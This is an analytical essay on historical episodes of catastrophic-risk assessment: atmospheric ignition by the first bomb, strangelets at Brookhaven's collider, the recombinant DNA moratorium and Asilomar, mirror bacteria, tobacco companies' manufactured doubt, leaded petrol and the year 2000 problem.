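The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and near 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. But a bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to that temperature, and the core of the first bomb could fit in a person's hands. Radiation escaping from that much hot air would also collide with electrons and carry off more of their energy, an effect physicists call Compton scattering.

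Compton also gave a very different account, according to the novelist Pearl Buck. In 1959 she reported that he had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that calculation had put the chance slightly lower. When Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

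In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent tried to reconcile the two accounts. He found nothing in the 1946 report that could be used to derive a probability. The report mentions only a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the number through a colleague, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that he probably did give the number.

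Bethe may have been right about the physics, and Compton about the risk he was willing to take. AI Impacts calculates that a risk of three in a million would have been equivalent to about 7,000 deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. Bethe's answer fits the mechanism view better, because someone who can show that a necessary step fails does not need a probability. But his answer did not reassure everyone who had to take the physics on trust. AI Impacts quotes one scientist's complaint that the worry had got into a document sent to Washington and that officials kept asking about it.

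When the physicists first took up the question, by 1942, no visible event had occurred. They had a mechanism they could check, but the few who knew of it had not yet agreed whether it would work. Their interests were mixed, because they wanted the bomb but would have died with everyone else if the mechanism had worked.

### Strangelets and the Brookhaven collider

In 1999, the reviewers of Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) published their reasoning before the machine started, so outsiders could check it in time. The collider was to smash gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the main alarm seems to have begun when the physicist Frank Wilczek, trying to calm fears about black holes, added that the collisions might produce strangelets, though he thought a disaster implausible. Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many strange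 quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei.

Wilczek then joined the committee that Brookhaven's director set up to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a revised version of the committee's report, concluded that a catastrophe would require four things:

- Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without outside pressure.
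- Very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter.
- A collision between heavy nuclei would have to be able to make such a lump.
- The stable form would have to carry a negative charge.

A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. It would then pick up electrons until it was negative again and repeat the process, perhaps until it had consumed the Earth. A positive strangelet would be harmless, because a cloud of electrons would form around it and keep other nuclei away.

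The committee thought every condition was unlikely, especially the third. The collisions are far too hot for strangelets to form easily, and physicists have compared forming one to making an ice cube in a furnace. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured production, the committee expected about one negative strangelet of a representative size in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2×10¹¹ collisions in its ten-year life, so the estimated risk was about 2×10⁻³⁵.

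Jaffe and colleagues also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. The strength of this evidence depends on which natural collisions count as similar to RHIC's. Iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, but collisions as heavy and as energetic as RHIC's are far rarer.

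Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, saw a further weakness in the lunar evidence. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up when it hit another nucleus. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space, where any slow strangelets produced would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of making a slow strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. The total risk over ten years of running RHIC is then below 2×10⁻⁸.

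The table gives the bounds from both papers. The last column shows each bound multiplied by a world population of 6 billion, as Kent did.

| Natural collisions used as evidence | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Upper bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron on the Moon, at the older accelerator's energies | 2×10⁻¹¹ (1 in 50 billion) | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron on the Moon, at the older accelerator's energies | 2×10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) | 12,000 |
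| Iron on iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energies | 1 (no bound) | 6 billion |
| Heavy nuclei meeting head-on in space | 2×10⁻⁸ (1 in 50 million) | 120 |

Dar and colleagues called their bound of 2×10⁻⁸ safe and stringent. Kent objected that, with 6 billion people at risk, this meant 120 expected deaths, and that no government would have allowed the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula replied that the multiplication was absurd. But insurers and safety regulators routinely make similar calculations, and Kent argued that a risk of killing everyone should count for at least as much as its expected deaths. He thought, by comparison with British limits on radiation risks, that a tolerable risk of global catastrophe should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even before counting future generations.

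These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. Kent accepted that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right, but he argued that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance is asking the public to accept any risk up to that level. Dar and colleagues also claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. By then it would have produced 10¹⁹ collisions, so a bound of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision would still allow up to about a 63 per cent chance that it had destroyed the Earth.

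The Brookhaven committee changed its position after Kent's criticism. In the first version of its report, it had said that bounds ten times weaker than those in the table left a comfortable margin of error. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) records that in the revised version the committee declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The committee also admitted that no empirical bound would cover strangelets with sufficiently awkward properties, such as one that lasted long enough to come to rest in the Earth but decayed before it could become part of a star.

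The case for safety therefore depended on the theoretical reasons to think the steps would fail. Jaffe and colleagues had always considered these reasons sufficient, and Kent did not dispute them. He objected to the bounds that were supposed to make the theory unnecessary, so his objection does little to weaken the mechanism view.

When Brookhaven's director set up the committee in 1999, physicists could describe the mechanism, and most who had studied it thought it would not cause harm. The laboratory wanted to run an experiment whose risk would fall on everyone. The alarm had come from press reports, and there had been no visible event.

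### How far to trust an argument about a mechanism

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons break lithium-7 up and release tritium, which fuels further fusion. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose crew fell ill, and one of the fishermen died.

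The designers worked at Los Alamos, where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had shown that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They understood nuclear physics as well as anyone and knew that lives depended on the answer, but they still left out a reaction. By the time governments first had to respond to the fallout, the designers' agreed prediction had proved wrong, their account of the mechanism had been incomplete, and the explosion had already provided a visible event. The interests of the weapons programme also conflicted with those of the islanders and fishermen.

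Such mistakes matter most when an expert says that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the expert's figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The overall probability is then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is therefore (0.999 × 10⁻⁹) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³), which is just over 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

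A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably a low estimate for the report. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from supernovae. If each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe given an error is 1 in 1,000, the possibility of such errors alone adds 3×10⁻⁶ to the risk of catastrophe, which is 150 times the bound that Dar and colleagues gave.

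In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the RHIC safety case. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so even if such catastrophes were common in the universe, observers would see none in their own planet's past. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years.

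The formula also shows that extremely small risk estimates matter little when the argument behind them could be flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made in CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Even if only one such argument in a billion is flawed, and only one flawed argument in a billion conceals a disaster, the risk is about 10⁻¹⁸, so it makes no practical difference whether the original estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻³⁰.

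The hardest number to justify is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 to illustrate the method, but admit that people have very little idea what the value should be. A flaw in an argument for safety is not itself evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues made a similar point about the cosmic-ray bounds, which could fail without strangelets being any easier to produce. If the chance of catastrophe after a failure were also 10⁻⁹, the total would stay at about 10⁻⁹. An arithmetic error in the 1946 report, for example, would probably not have meant that the air could ignite, since the physicists had exaggerated the danger throughout. Leaving out a reaction, as the Castle Bravo designers did, could have been much more serious.

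Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 1,000, the risk from mistaken arguments falls from 10⁻⁶ with one argument to 10⁻⁹ with two. But Kent warned that the arguments about RHIC were not fully independent, because the bounds from the Moon and the stars also relied on theories about how strangelets behave.

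Ord and colleagues address the objection that the formula could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal and the risks cancel out. A mechanism gives people a reason to think that one choice is more dangerous than the other, even when they cannot say by how much. This matters when nobody has a reliable calculation of the risk, as was true of recombinant DNA in 1974 and, as AI Impacts points out, is true of advanced AI now.

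## Acting when the mechanism cannot be quantified

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy the air would gain with the energy it would lose, and so showed that it would not burn. Biologists had no such calculation in the early 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They could describe how an altered bacterium might start an epidemic, but several steps depended on unknown facts, and often only the worrying experiments could supply them. They stopped some of the work without an estimate of the risk.

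### Berg's experiment and the 1974 moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus, to find out whether the virus could carry them into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. In June his student Janet Mertz described the work at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Biologists constantly use the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that if *E. coli* carrying the virus's genes got into a laboratory worker, the bacteria might multiply, spread to other people and perhaps cause cancer.

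Accounts differ on whether Berg meant to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that this was part of the plan and that Berg postponed it that autumn. The historian Yi (2025) also describes a proposal by Mertz to do it. But according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had no such intention, and held back because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

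Berg then arranged a conference on the dangers of tumour viruses, which about 100 scientists attended in January 1973. They found no evidence that any virus they worked with had caused cancer in people. SV40 had contaminated some early polio vaccine, but the available data on several million recipients did not suggest any change in cancer rates. A participant from Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, answered that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have had nothing to do with the research.

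Five months later, in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of San Francisco told a Gordon conference, one of a series of informal research meetings, that he and Stanley Cohen at Stanford had combined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. The work raised new concerns, and those still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the danger. They acknowledged in their letter that "no hazard has yet been established" (quoted in Sundaram, 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*), but called for the possibility to be taken seriously.

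The academy turned to Berg, whose committee reported in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Eleven scientists, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer, signed the published letter. Some microbiologists resented the letter. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection in Britain, wished the committee had put its case "less pompously". But Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that scientists universally observed the moratorium, even though many doubted the concerns were valid.

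When the Gordon conference voted in 1973, biologists knew that the first step of the mechanism worked but could not put a probability on the later steps. They had no consensus that harm was likely, and no visible event had occurred. Their interests were partly aligned with caution, because they would lose research time but might also be the first people infected.

### How Asilomar reached agreement

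About 150 biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium. Watson now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify in advance might bring police into the laboratory.

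Other biologists thought the proposals too lax. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote a one-person minority report, in which he asked that work with the DNA of animal viruses wait for safer methods. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say.

The organisers had made agreement easier by narrowing the question. They left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, and critics have blamed them for it ever since. Berg and Singer (1995) reply in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the organisers left out the wider ethical questions deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were still speculative.

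Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, then helped the participants agree on precautions even though they did not agree on the risk. He asked whether anyone believed that the work carried no hazard at all, and led a session on biological containment, the use of organisms altered so that they cannot survive outside the laboratory. The participants went on to rank experiments roughly by danger and set stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones.

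For some experiments, the NIH later required strains of *E. coli* in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab. Nobody knew how likely a survivor was to cause disease. But biologists could measure survival, and reducing it made the work safer whatever that chance was.

On the last morning Berg called a vote on a provisional statement that most work should resume under safeguards and some experiments should wait. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen said he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

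Fredrickson does not name Boyer among the opponents, but Boyer disliked the meeting. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Feelings at Asilomar meeting, Herbert Boyer*, he said that the scientists seemed to be regulating themselves to avoid government regulation, and he called this "self-serving".

Some evidence supports Boyer's suspicion. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists how courts and government agencies might hold them liable, and Fredrickson writes that this strengthened their resolve to finish the job themselves. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) adds that one organiser knew of an application to patent the technique and kept quiet about it. If the news had got out, people might have thought that the scientists wanted any rules that would let them resume work and profit from it.

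Berg says that the participants wanted the science to move forward and did not want to leave the rules to others. But a wish to avoid outside control better explains why they wrote rules than why they had stopped work. Berg points out that they raised the issue before anyone could raise it against them.

An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The NIH could enforce the guidelines without a law because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw its support. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, other federal agencies made the few private laboratories comply as well.

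The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research it also funds. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 but passed none. In January 1979 the NIH eased the rules for *E. coli*, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

### Whether the pause was a mistake

Berg wrote in 2004 that the scientists who had seen no risk had turned out to be right. By then, biologists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. The rules cannot explain most of this safety record, because biologists went on experimenting safely after the NIH relaxed them, and good high schools now teach the technique. The warning was therefore a false alarm, at least for ordinary experiments. The record is weaker evidence about work with highly dangerous pathogens, which the conference asked biologists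 not to do.

According to AI Impacts, Berg recalled in 2015 that the committee's members believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. Because of that uncertainty, they asked the world's biologists to stop work.

Pausing research because of a risk that cannot be quantified can be reasonable if the pause is cheap. Suppose that a pause costs $10 million in delayed research, and that the rules drawn up during it would prevent an epidemic costing $100 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of the epidemic is above 1 in 10,000. A biologist who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and a colleague who puts it at 1 in 100 disagree by a factor of ten, but both should support the pause. If the pause cost $500 million, the threshold would be 1 in 200, and only the colleague should support it. So people need a precise estimate, or agreement on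 one, only when their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

Fredrickson insists that anyone judging Asilomar should ignore both the absence of harm and the benefits of the technique in later years, because the participants could not have known of either. By that standard the moratorium was sound, since the biologists had little data and it lasted about seven months.

The strict rules that followed are harder to defend. Anderson and a colleague had presented evidence at Asilomar that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria. The debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb such evidence, and experts did not dismiss the idea that the strain might become a serious hazard until another conference in 1977. The NIH did not ease the rules until 1979.

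Meanwhile, some researchers could work only in scarce high-containment laboratories. According to the magazine Distillations, Berg told a senator that the bitter public dispute had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Berg and Singer still regard the guidelines as a model, because officials relaxed them as knowledge accumulated. Regulators sometimes keep strict rules long after they know that a risk is minimal.

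### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a living cell in which all these molecules had the opposite form.

Chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades. They cannot reproduce, and some may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system does not react to them. The same properties could be dangerous in a living cell. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that enzymes and immune receptors work by fitting the shape of their target. Many would not fit a mirror molecule.

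A mirror bacterium that got into a person, an animal or a plant might therefore multiply largely undetected by the immune system. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria and the microbes that eat them might be unable to attack it, so it could multiply where ordinary bacteria would not. Its one clear disadvantage would be that it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. The argument that it would be dangerous assumes that it could still find enough food.

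Biologists can test parts of this mechanism on separate molecules, but they cannot test all of it without building the organism. They also have less experience to draw on than Berg's generation did. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala told Michigan Public (2025) that the scientists at Asilomar were discussing how to combine properties of different organisms, whereas biologists may now be able to engineer something that does not exist in nature.

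Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* in December 2024 (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They called for a broad discussion of how to proceed, and a 299-page technical report set out the evidence. They thought that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that the bacteria would be safe. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms might be feasible within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the 38 had spent years working toward the technology.

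Several of the scientists who warned about mirror organisms had regarded creating one as a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. On Miller's account of consensus, their agreement is better evidence because their professional interests favoured the opposite conclusion. The group also included immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists, who could examine different steps of the argument.

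The main scientific objection is that a mirror bacterium might be bad at causing disease. British government advisers have pointed out that its reversed structure could help it evade immunity but could also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells. KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from October 2026, mentions this doubt and adds that nobody can claim such an organism would certainly destroy all life, since nobody has observed one. Another worry is that careless restrictions could stop useful work on mirror drugs. Those who want limits mostly accept this and would forbid only the creation of self-reproducing cells.

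John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea. Glass is one of the 38 authors, so his impression is not independent evidence of how far their colleagues agree. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes him but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, June 2026) described scientists as still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

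Official bodies have taken up the warning. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board said that mirror cells might in some scenarios spread among people or in the environment, with potentially catastrophic results. The World Health Organization estimated that the technology was at least about a decade away. In July the research institute RAND proposed a strategy for ensuring that nobody creates mirror life, and in September specialists met in Singapore to discuss the risk. But none of this binds laboratories or funders. KZ24.news reports that *The Economist* was still urging countries to agree not to fund mirror organisms and to monitor orders for unusual biochemical components, which suggests that no general agreement of that kind yet existed.

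When the 38 scientists published their warning in December 2024, they had a plausible mechanism that nobody could test as a whole. They agreed among themselves, but the wider field had yet to respond. Interests were largely aligned because few people stood to lose much, and no visible event had occurred.

### How much the low cost explains

In both episodes the field was small, and respected scientists warned against work that they or their colleagues wanted to do, so it was hard to dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to research. The commercial stakes were also modest, despite the patent application, because the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974 and nobody sells mirror bacteria. Both groups asked for a pause before anyone had a settled estimate of the risk.

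The 1974 moratorium is good evidence that recognition does not require expert consensus that a danger is real. Eleven people asked for it, and biologists who thought they were mistaken complied. Almost everyone at Asilomar the following year voted for precautions, so it is fair to say that biologists there agreed on a more modest claim, that nobody could rule the danger out, but this does not describe the summer of 1974 well. Mirror bacteria are weaker evidence against the consensus view, because the people who raised the alarm had already reached agreement across several disciplines.

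The more serious reply is that the pauses required little sacrifice. Biologists in 1974 gave up seven months of certain experiments, and those in 2024 gave up an organism that nobody could yet build. When a precaution requires so little, people with very different estimates of a risk can support it, as in the example of the epidemic. The two cases therefore do not show whether a more demanding precaution needs consensus. Berg doubts that his model would work where economic self-interest is strong or where opponents have had time to organise, and recent calls to pace AI development face far greater commercial interests than he did.

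People don't always take a precaution just because it is easy, though. Around 2005, some researchers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence became keen to send messages into space, and colleagues feared this might attract a hostile civilisation. Waiting would have had almost no downside. Yet AI Impacts found that the researchers argued about it at conferences for ten years without agreeing on any rules, and someone sent another message in 2017.

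Supporters of sending messages argued that extraterrestrials could probably detect Earth's radio signals anyway, and neither side could check what would happen after a message arrived. Berg's critics, by contrast, could point to a virus that caused tumours in hamsters and a bacterium that lived in people. The biologists also depended on one main funder that could enforce whatever they agreed, which fits Loke's conclusion that successful self-restraint requires several conditions to hold at once.

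## The view that interests decide which risks are recognised

Berg doubted that a pause like his would work where economic self-interest was strong. Supporters of the interests view would extend that doubt to most technological dangers. They think whether knowledge of a harm spreads depends on who would have to pay for acting on it, because those people can always ask for more evidence.

A safety rule might cost each of ten firms $100 million and be worth $300 to each of ten million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, so the rule would be worth having. But each firm could sensibly spend millions fighting it, while few people would give up a weekend to defend a rule worth $300 to them.

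On this view, the other three conditions often depend on interests too. Firms can pay scientists to keep a dispute alive, which delays consensus. They can also leave a mechanism unstudied and blame accidents on careless workers.

### How the cigarette companies manufactured doubt

The average American smoked about 49 cigarettes in 1900 and more than 3,000 in 1950. Lung cancer killed hardly anyone in 1900, but it killed an estimated 4,000 Americans in 1935 and nearly three times as many a decade later. *Written Direct*, the historian Allan Brandt's sworn testimony for a US government lawsuit against tobacco companies, describes how doctors tried to explain the rise. Some attributed it to better diagnosis or longer lives, and others blamed cars and asphalt.

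In 1950 two studies made those explanations much harder to defend. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham compared 684 American lung cancer patients with people without the disease, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill made a similar comparison in Britain. Both pairs found a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. Magazines reported the findings, and cigarette sales and tobacco companies' share prices fell.

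On 14 December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, brought together the heads of the major tobacco companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Only Liggett declined to come. The executives had not met as a group since a conviction for price-fixing in 1939. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature".

John Hill, whose public relations firm Hill & Knowlton advised the tobacco companies, thought that plain denial would look self-interested and proposed that they fund research instead. In January 1954 the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in 448 newspapers. In it, they said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to support research.

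The promise let the companies treat the question as open until the research was finished, and they controlled the research. Hill & Knowlton executives and industry scientists chose the scientific director. The executive director had no scientific background, and company lawyers oversaw the work with lawsuits in mind. The committee paid mainly for studies of the basic biology of cancer. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the law firm Covington & Burling wrote in 1963 that most of this research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

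This method, which critics call manufactured doubt, exploited a real gap in knowledge. Doll and Hill had strong statistical evidence, but nobody could yet trace every step from smoke to tumour. A company could therefore demand a complete mechanism, dismiss other evidence as mere statistics, and fund research that was unlikely to settle the matter. It could also take advantage of ministers who wait for experts to agree, because a few well-publicised dissenters may be enough to delay a decision.

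Some company scientists were less doubtful in private. In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds reviewed the evidence and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A 1969 Brown & Williamson document, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, includes the sentence "Doubt is our product". In a 1972 memorandum, which SourceWatch quotes from the court's opinion, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

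Oreskes and her fellow historian Erik Conway made these methods widely known in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). *Social Studies of Science and denialism* cites them for the claim that other industries later adopted the cigarette makers' methods, and *The science of spin* names asbestos and opioid manufacturers among those that obscured evidence of harm. The cigarette companies may have learned some of these methods from other industries. The sugar industry had set up a research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

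Brandt testified for one side in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, but he relied heavily on the papers of the companies and their advisers. The judge, Gladys Kessler (2006), found that the companies had falsely denied and minimised the harm for decades. She also found that scientists had not reached a consensus before the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. So some of the delay before then was due to honest uncertainty, though it is hard to say how much.

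The companies could not stop the government from recognising the danger. The Surgeon General's committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles and held smoking responsible for a 70 per cent higher death rate among smokers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The companies went on calling the case unproven until the late 1990s. They also promoted voluntary codes they knew were ineffective, partly to head off binding rules, according to a 1989 planning document cited in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The corrective advertisements that Kessler ordered did not run until 2017, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. So the companies' interests probably did more to delay an adequate response than to delay recognition.

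When the tobacco companies first responded together in December 1953, experts had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, but they had not reached a consensus and only partly understood the mechanism. Prevention was against the companies' interests, and the visible rise in lung cancer deaths still had rival explanations.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors began to promote tetraethyl lead, a liquid that prevents petrol from exploding too early in an engine. Doctors had known since ancient times that lead was a poison, so the makers of leaded petrol could not say that the danger of lead was unproven, as cigarette makers could say about smoke.

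In 1924 workers who handled tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey became severely ill. Five died, and four fifths of those affected had convulsions, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. In his speech, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he asked whether the government would take scientific advice or let commercial interests override everything else.

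The US Public Health Service held a hearing the following month. The makers suspended sales, then resumed them in 1926 after an official committee found no good grounds for a ban. Its reason was that the men who died had handled the concentrated liquid, while pedestrians breathed very dilute exhaust, and nobody had measured the effects of small doses over many years.

The government left most of that research to the industry. Robert Kehoe, the medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, was the leading American authority on lead for about four decades. The companies that profited from the additive paid for his laboratory in Cincinnati. Kehoe found lead in people who lived far from traffic and argued that the body had always contained some lead and could cope with it below a certain level. He expected critics to demonstrate harm, but few had the money to look for it.

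Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident in the 1950s, when he was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth and lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He built an unusually clean laboratory to measure very small amounts. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, and he and his colleagues later showed that lead in Greenland's snow had risen steeply since the 1940s. Kehoe had treated a common level as natural. Later measurements supported Patterson. At its peak, leaded petrol raised lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the expected natural level, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*.

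Patterson's results did not produce a consensus quickly. In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit lead in petrol on health grounds. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, because it contradicted conventional wisdom. The EPA went ahead because it read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm.

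By then the carmakers' interests had changed. They planned to meet new limits on exhaust gases by fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so most of their 1975 models needed unleaded petrol. General Motors, which had once promoted the lead additive, now wanted drivers to have petrol without it. DuPont later made a similar reversal over chlorofluorocarbons. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third as sales of leaded petrol declined. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

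The timing of the American phase-out fits the interests view, but Patterson's measurements and catalytic converters arrived within about ten years of each other, so the dates cannot show which mattered more. Other countries provide stronger evidence, because many of them kept selling leaded petrol for decades after the measurements were published. This suggests that scientific evidence was not enough where producers and refiners had no reason to change.

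When the US government first responded in 1925, experts disagreed about the danger to the public. They knew the substance was poisonous but not how it affected people at low doses. Prevention was against the makers' interests, and the workers' deaths had already made the harm visible.

### The year 2000 problem

Most of the people who had to pay for repairing computers before 2000 would themselves have suffered if nobody had made the repairs. Early programmers had saved scarce storage space by writing years with two digits, and many assumed that someone would replace their programs long before the end of the century. A pension program, for example, might work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from the last two digits of the current year. This would give the correct age of 34 in 1999 (99 − 65), but −65 in 2000 (00 − 65). The program might then reject the record, stop running,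 or ignore the minus sign, treat the 35-year-old as 65 and pay them a pension.

In principle, programmers only had to find every two-digit year and turn it into a four-digit one. The New York Review of Books explained that this was a huge task in practice because programs stored dates in many obscure ways, and nobody could easily tell which of the world's roughly 50 billion embedded microchips, including those in medical devices and industrial plants, also depended on dates.

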